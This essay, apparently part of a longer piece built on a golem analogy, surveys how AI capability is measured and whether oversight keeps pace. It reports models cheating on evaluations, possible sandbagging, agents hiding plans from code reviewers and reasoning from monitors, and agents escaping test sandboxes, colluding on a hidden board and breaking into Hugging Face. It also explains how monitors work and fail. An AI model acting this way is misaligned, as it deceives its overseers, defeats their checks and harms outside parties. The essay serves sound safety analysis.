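The table shows how much the horizon has grown. The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 update and predate a correction METR made in March.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
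| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The measured growth rate depends on the starting year. In the January update, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, it grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively.

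The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original set of 170 tasks with the new one, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Because the horizons of recent models rose and those of older models fell, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

The competing doubling times lead to different predictions, which can be tested against later models. Going from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to a 40-hour working week requires 2.9 doublings, which would take about 19 months at the slowest rate, 12.5 at the middle rate and 8.5 at the fastest.

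On November 20, 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra came out about nine months after Claude Opus 4.5, so the fastest rate came closest to matching this result. This is only a rough check, because METR had changed its tasks again and "about a working week" is a round figure.

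*METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, estimated recent growth at about ten times a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still growth of about ten times a year, so growth had not slowed by November.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR could measure early models well because it had many tasks both shorter and longer than those the models could complete half the time. By February 2026, METR described even its enlarged set as "nearly saturated". The set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, people had provided times for just five of those, and none was longer than 30 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

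The horizon depends heavily on results from easier tasks because there are few hard tasks to fix the far end of the curve. In March 2026 METR showed this by recalculating Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones. The model had actually failed some very easy tasks, which flattened the whole curve and pushed the 50% point further out.

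METR's correction that month concerned the same weakness. Its fitting procedure had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Using other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR thinks the largest uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

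The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, 66 hours, is more than 12 times the lower end. A horizon that doubles every four months takes over 14 months to grow 12-fold. Elijah could not have used his last twelve days if he had known the golem's height only to within a year's growth.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that such wide intervals can't separate models that plainly differ, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This slightly overstates the problem. METR points out that the intervals include the uncertainty from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas in practice different models attempt mostly the same ones. This makes it easier to tell which of two models is better than to say how good either one is.

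In June 2026 cheating made the problem much worse. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR got three different horizons from the same runs:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, its usual rule.
- 71 hours if it discards the attempts that involved cheating, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
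- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates a model's ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for a different skill, though people trying to control a model would also want to know that it can find a way around the rules.

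The November results include much longer tasks than the old ones, so METR can again draw some conclusions about the best models. The publication's full title adds that their capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A 100-hour task takes a person two and a half working weeks, and METR needs several people to do each one to get a reliable time. At the current pace, models would go from 40-hour tasks to 100-hour ones in less than five months.

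### Why one number misleads

Unlike a golem's height, a model's time horizon depends on the success rate chosen. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on METR's original tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures are 12 hours and about 70 minutes.

Which horizon matters depends on the worry. A model left in charge of a computer network has to be reliable, so even the 80% horizon may overstate what it can be trusted to do. If the worry is that a model could break into the network, one success is enough, and with a 50% chance each time, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

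Real attempts aren't independent, though. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If it had an even chance on each inconsistent task, it would complete about half of all the tasks with one attempt and about two thirds with five.

The software around a model, called a harness, can change the result as much as the success rate does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, whose rules a model has to work out by playing. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that included features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is fairer for comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models, but the higher one is closer to what it can do when well equipped, which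 is more relevant to whether people can control it. Either score is a fast rise from March, when the best frontier model scored about 0.5%.

Models also do much worse on real work than on tidy tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's tests overstate these lengths 41-fold and 33-fold, respectively. He also argues that the length of real tasks AI can handle is growing much more slowly than the extrapolations suggest.

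Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean 40 hours of an OpenAI researcher's work. The success rates that OpenAI reported for October put the 50% horizon for its real research at two or three hours. But some of the gap arises because METR bases its times on contractors, who take longer than a specialist who knows the project. The evidence for slow growth is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. If they handed over harder tasks, the success rate would understate the improvement.

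The models' main weakness seems to be judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two open-ended tests in METR's November results. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and cautions that other work may not have sped up as much.

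### A single score that rises steadily

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. It assigns each test a difficulty and each model a capability, choosing the values that best explain each model's test scores. When models get nearly everything right on an easy test, harder tests still measure the differences between them, so no single test has to cover the whole range. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 150 and GPT-6 Astra 167.

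Since late 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. By a rule of thumb that Naam mentions, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The two rates imply doublings every 4.3 and 3.7 months respectively, close to METR's latest estimate. The agreement is encouraging, but the measures aren't fully independent, since both rely heavily on tests that a program can mark.

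Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such scale has equal units. A degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 150 to 155 on the index is the same improvement as going from 160 to 165. If he is right, the shape of the line on the chart can't show whether capability is growing steadily or speeding up. Time horizons have the same problem, because the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be harder or easier than the step from 20-hour to 40-hour tasks. Elijah didn't have this problem with the golem, because a centimeter is the same length anywhere on its body.

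This objection doesn't affect the order of the scores, which is informative. But a top score doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which had the highest scores on the index.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197*, a December 2026 edition of his newsletter, that OpenAI has suggested another single measure, *perplexity*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of a model's loss, and corresponds to how many equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7. Measuring it requires no contractors or 100-hour tasks, but a drop of 0.7 does not by itself show whether a model has learned to write a working cyberattack.

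### Can an ability appear suddenly?

Researchers argued for several years over whether abilities could jump suddenly while loss fell smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. GPT-3 models with fewer than about 13 billion parameters, for instance, could hardly do three-digit addition. The paper called an ability *emergent* if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

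Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many jumps in ability came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time gives a correct answer 0.1% of the time. At 80% per token it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are scored. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

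Later work supported parts of both positions. Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Snell and colleagues (2024) found that training small models further on a task could reveal an ability before it appeared in larger ones, in some cases early enough to predict the results of models trained with four times the computation.

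Schaeffer's explanation makes jumps easier to predict, but they can still do harm. Software with one wrong token may not run, so the strict score is often the one that matters in practice. Similarly, a golem that grows 2% a day may be unable to reach the front door latch one day and able to open it the next. Elijah can predict when this will happen if he measures the golem and knows the height of the latch. AI researchers often don't know how capable a model must be to do a task until a model does it.

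### Models that recognize a test

A golem that stooped whenever someone came to measure it would look shorter than it was. The corresponding problem in AI is *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

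Awareness of being tested distorts tests of behavior the most. If a model refuses to sabotage a project because it suspects a trap, researchers learn little about what it would do in a real situation. METR therefore took some comfort in GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI could detect worse behavior. METR added that it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. The tests alone can't show whether a model with a better result behaves better or hides its misbehavior better.

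Tests of capability are less vulnerable as long as the model tries its best. But a model might do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biological tests, and Mowshowitz worries that sandbagging could be part of the reason. A small drop is weak evidence of sandbagging, because ordinary variation or a change in training could also cause one. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating had the opposite effect to sandbagging, because it raised the model's score.

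### Has measurement given enough warning?

AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, AISI's results were above that trend. AI did get better at hacking, as the trend predicted. But anyone who used the trend to plan would have expected to have more time than they did, as Elijah would if he underestimated how fast his golem was growing.

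Forecasters who extended METR's curve had a similar experience. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) revisits Cotra's January prediction that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative. If the November figure for GPT-6 Astra is right, the horizon had reached the top of her range by September.

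Some people expected faster progress. According to Naam, the AI 2027 scenario, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, originally predicted that by late 2026 models would complete tasks that take people months. A working week is far short of that. In August 2025 a commenter in tdo's thread called GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the same scenario, which put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter was right about 2025, but Naam's chart shows Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was only a few months early on that measure.

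The acceleration at Anthropic mostly surprised people by being larger than they expected. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial speedup, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. One reason is that the public can measure only the models it can use. Charts of released models could be read as steady progress with a single jump, and the acceleration became clear when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models.

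The golem comparison fails most plainly on measurement, because everyone in Elijah's house sees the same golem on the same day, while an AI company can test a model months before anyone else knows it exists. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that companies still decide whether outside evaluators get access. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

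Publication adds more delay. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March and added the result to its chart on May 8. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 40% in two months.

People can still get useful warning from an imprecise test if they act on the upper end of its range. A company that had decided to add safeguards as soon as a 40-hour horizon was plausible would have done so by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6's interval reached 66 hours, seven months before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Like Emden's rabbi, the company might have acted earlier than it needed to. The rule stops being useful when the range gets too wide, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose interval without the cheating ran to 11,400 hours. Almost any level is then plausible, and the company would need better tests to estimate how much time it had.

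## Does human control of AI stay the same while capability grows?

In the story, the maker's reach is fixed, but people who build AI can invent new means of control, and they can use AI to do it. In 2026, researchers used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in other models, and the time OpenAI took to notice escaped agents fell from eleven days to fifteen minutes. In the same year, however, OpenAI's best model became harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

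Control has at least four parts: understanding what a system is doing, directing it toward what people want, detecting when it does something else, and stopping it. In Arnold's letter, only stopping fails, because the golem obeys and is in plain view. With AI, any of the four can fail while the others still work.

*Scalable oversight* means methods by which weaker supervisors, often with help from AI, check the work of stronger systems. If these methods work, human control can grow along with AI capability.

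### A weak teacher and a strong student

Companies use human ratings to help teach models how to behave. People mark answers as good or bad, and training makes the good kind more likely. This stops working when people can't tell which answers are good, for example when a model writes a million lines of complicated code.

Nobody could test this directly in 2023, because no model was far beyond human ability. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the human's place:

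1. Train a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers, and have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels.
3. For comparison, train the same large model on correct answers. Its score is the ceiling.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has closed 10 points of a 20-point gap, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 100% means the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones.

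On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a much weaker model, at the level of GPT-2, typically recovered about half of the gap between the weaker model's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct labels. A model can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned a lot from text, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues raised the figure to nearly 80% by also rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels.

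The other tasks went less well. On chess puzzles, the PGR was above 40% for some small gaps between supervisor and student, but close to zero with the weakest supervisors. On the third task, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. This is the worst result for control, because companies use such predictions to train their models' behavior.

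Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes, especially when the gap between them was wide and training went on too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It finds that the main limits come from the quality of the weak supervisor and the goal of the training, and it advises against training the strong model on weak labels for too long.

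In chess, a small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained the next, and the largest model performed better than if the smallest had trained it directly. The same approach helped only a little with language tasks and not at all with predicting preferences.

GPT-4 is now 41 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so these results are dated. They may also overstate how well people could supervise superhuman models. Burns and colleagues point out that GPT-4 was trained on plenty of human-level work, which made its abilities easier to bring out, whereas nobody has written superhuman examples to train a future model on. A future model might also copy human errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors.

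### What happens as the gap widens?

The student in that experiment had no reason to fool its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, told models to try. They set up four games in which one model, the overseer, tries to catch or contain another:

- Debate: two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and the overseer has to pick the right one.
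- Mafia: five villagers, who are the overseers, try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them.
- Backdoor Code: a model hides harmful behavior in a program, and the overseer inspects the code.
- Wargames: a model plays an AI that wants to escape from a company, the overseer plays its monitor, and a third model narrates and decides the outcome.

Each model received two *Elo ratings* per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess and turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If *G* is the overseer's rating and *H* is its opponent's, the overseer wins with probability

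*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400)).

Equal ratings give it a 50% chance. An overseer 200 points behind wins 24% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. When two models are 400 points apart on Chatbot Arena, voters prefer the stronger one about 91% of the time.

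| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a general gap of 400 | Which side gains more from general capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Overseer |

Debate's success rate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. In general, oversight succeeds less often as the capability gap between the AI and its overseer widens. This is close to Elijah's situation, in which the golem grows beyond his reach.

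The last column shows what happens if the overseer improves too. Suppose the overseer and its opponent both gain 400 points of general capability, and each of those points adds one point to the overseer's skill at the game but only half a point to its opponent's. The overseer then gains 200 points on its opponent. If it started 200 points behind, its chance of winning rises from 24% to 50%. If the rates are swapped, it ends up 400 points behind and its chance falls to 9%. As in the earlier model of the golem and the arm, the outcome depends on which side's skill grows faster.

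In three of the four games, oversight gets easier as both sides improve, provided the gap between them stays the same. The exception, Backdoor Code, may be less bad than it seems. Stronger models did better at it because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that did. Their advantage should therefore run out when nearly all of a model's backdoors work.

These games differ greatly from real oversight. Engels and colleagues note that the backdoors were often obvious to humans, that real debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that role-playing an AI's escape is very different from a real escape. I put more weight on the pattern than on any of the percentages.

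### A chain of overseers

Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in small steps, which they call *nested scalable oversight*. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The estimates in the table already assume the best number of steps.

Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. In one of the paper's examples, a model is 500 points above its overseer in general capability and 300 points better at the game, and each side gains one game point per point of general capability. Under the paper's formula, a single step succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 43% of the time and both succeed 18% of the time. With three, each succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

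The risk of losing control compounds over time. If every new generation of AI brought a 10% chance of losing control for good, the chance of still having control would fall below half after seven generations. People who improved their methods just enough to keep the risk at 10% would probably lose control in the end. To avoid that, they would need to keep making each generation safer than the last, or build fewer generations.

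### Using AI to correct AI

The strongest evidence that control can improve is an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research, the work of getting models to behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten known problems, including deception, power seeking, agreeing with users who are wrong, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours.

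An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got a score back. It could also read the other agents' results. The score combined three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect result the training had closed:

(new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

Each method's score was the geometric mean of these fractions, found by multiplying them together and taking the corresponding root. A method that closed half the distance on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero, which made it hard to do well by fixing only the easiest test.

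The agents reduced all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly worsened a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unfair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The costs are more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so a company that buys more computation to make its models more capable could also buy much more of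 this kind of safety work.

In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The corrected model scored 65% on an audit of its behavior, against 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. The test shows that a model can correct a slightly stronger one, but not that a long chain of such corrections would work.

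Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 cases of cheating by the agents among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of them the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. None of the cheats became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a future agent might.

The bigger limitation is that the agents had benchmarks to aim at. If nobody has noticed a problem or found a way to measure it, the agents have nothing to improve. Some problems may also appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. In 48 hours, an agent can fit in 96 half-hour trials but only one 48-hour trial. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

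### Reading a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its steps in a *chain of thought*, which a person or another AI can read for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers use this monitoring along with other methods, but warns that the opportunity to monitor models this way might be fragile.

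In March 2026, human control of AI looked fairly sturdy. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning. One task was to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in the reasoning. A model that can't do this would presumably struggle to disguise a plan. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most models succeeded less than 10% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time on long chains of thought. GPT-5.2 used a forbidden word, identified the mistake, and then used the word four more times.

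By September this had changed. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions about its reasoning 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. These chains of reasoning were shorter than the ones behind the 0.3% figure, and short chains are easier to control, so it is fairer to compare these three models with each other. When researchers told Astra that it was under observation, it sometimes wrote much less reasoning. It wrote none in some successful simulated attacks.

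OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the model could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors when told to, and could deliberately do badly on a test without anyone noticing. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that the model hid messages inside innocent-looking text.

The same document describes Astra as better behaved than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. I think most of that improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better on other tests of whether it respects limits. But a model that is harder to monitor could also get fewer flags because the monitors miss more, and we can't tell from the number of flags how much of the drop comes from better behavior.

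On November 10, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave two reasons to expect the trend to continue. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, can solve harder problems without writing anything down. And both reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can make a model's reasoning more controllable. The second finding contradicts the reassuring result of the March study, about eight months earlier, in which reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers cut controllability more than tenfold.

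The finding about perplexity is the closest parallel in this research to Elijah's problem, where the golem's growth put the letter out of his reach. Better prediction is a large part of what makes a model more capable, and it also lets the model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

OpenAI calls both of its measures imperfect. Inc. Russia's report on the study adds that in some tests, the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. It also mentions an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, so a company can partly choose how readable its models' reasoning is.

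Human control also depends on how a model is designed. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which a model passes its work through the same layers repeatedly, so that part of its reasoning never becomes words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited their use of the technique. OpenAI decided how far to take it, whereas Elijah has no say in how much his golem grows.

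Some of the lost monitorability may be recoverable. In December, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its answer. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn to write whatever satisfies one. They tried it on three experimental models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made less readable in different ways, and it helped all three. Astra may be a harder case because it can do more without writing.

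### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environments and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they were mainly looking for ways to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and after a security alert on July 19, OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI stopped the test runs, quarantined the main model's parameters and later paused some of its training.

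Humans managed to stop the agents but had failed, to varying degrees, to direct them. Some agents recognized in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their task and carried on, while others refused to take part.

OpenAI failed to detect the agents in time even though it had the means. It was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know what that meant. OpenAI later estimated that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This resembles the early part of Elijah's story, when he can still reach the letter but leaves it alone.

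Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

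OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, and *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers. The first looks for warning patterns in a model's internal activity, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes. AI reviewers then examine the model's reasoning and actions, and other AI agents investigate anything suspicious before people respond.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors, so this was an easy test. A new case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet without permission, the system flagged it within 15 minutes,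 and a person was looking at the alert three minutes later.

### Do the parts fail together?

Multiple safeguards help most when they fail independently. Suppose a model breaks its rules in one task out of 100, and monitors miss one violation in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, a violation goes unnoticed once in 10,000 tasks. But if the model tends to hide its reasoning when it breaks a rule, the monitors might miss half the violations, and one would go unnoticed in every 200 tasks.

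OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that monitors would find it harder to catch if it tried to hide. But when the UK's AI Security Institute ran simulations in which Astra was supposed to stay within a set task, it completed an attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognized the task's limits in its reasoning and exceeded them anyway. It exceeded them much less often when the researchers spelled out that anything not listed was off limits, so people can still direct Astra better by giving clearer orders.

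People need to detect a problem before they will shut down an AI system, and then they need to act quickly. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It eventually wants the most serious cases to trigger a shutdown automatically. That would be faster than any person, but the shutdown would depend entirely on the monitors.

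Detection of open misbehavior has improved a great deal since July, probably faster than the models did. Much of the gain came from extending OpenAI's existing monitors to work they hadn't covered. They now cover all of its most advanced reinforcement learning and evaluations, so OpenAI can't get the same gain again. Further progress will have to come from better methods, and the hardest case is a model that hides what it is doing. Automated researchers could help with that case if someone can build a good benchmark for hidden misbehavior, which is difficult when a model may recognize that it is being tested.

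## What changes when there are many developers instead of one maker?

In Arnold's letter and in Grimm's retelling, many other households also keep golems, and they erase the alef in time. A household that does this has to do its own housework again, but it doesn't fall behind its neighbors, because a neighbor's taller golem takes nothing from it.

An AI developer that stops falls behind, and rivals that keep going can take its customers, researchers and investors. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post about Anthropic, the company warned investors before its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. The post also reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the delay had probably used up much of its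 several-month lead.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how this pressure affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters.

- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
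- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works.

The last quantity, *e*, is *enmity*. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If μ is small, a weak team can win by skipping precautions.

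Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. Suppose first that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and letting a rival win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), a difference of *s* × *e*, so it gains ε × *s* × *e* ÷ μ. But the team had a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε ÷ *n*. The gain and the cost balance when

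*s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Adding teams makes each one less careful because a team that will probably lose the race has less to lose by taking a risk.

The calculation changes if every team knows the others' capability. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team has to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth *s* − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s* × (1 − *e*), so it is better off overtaking only if *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety at Δ ÷ *e* and wins. If the lead is 0.1 and enmity (*e*) is 1, the leader's safety is 0.1, and there is a 90% chance of disaster.

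The table shows the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

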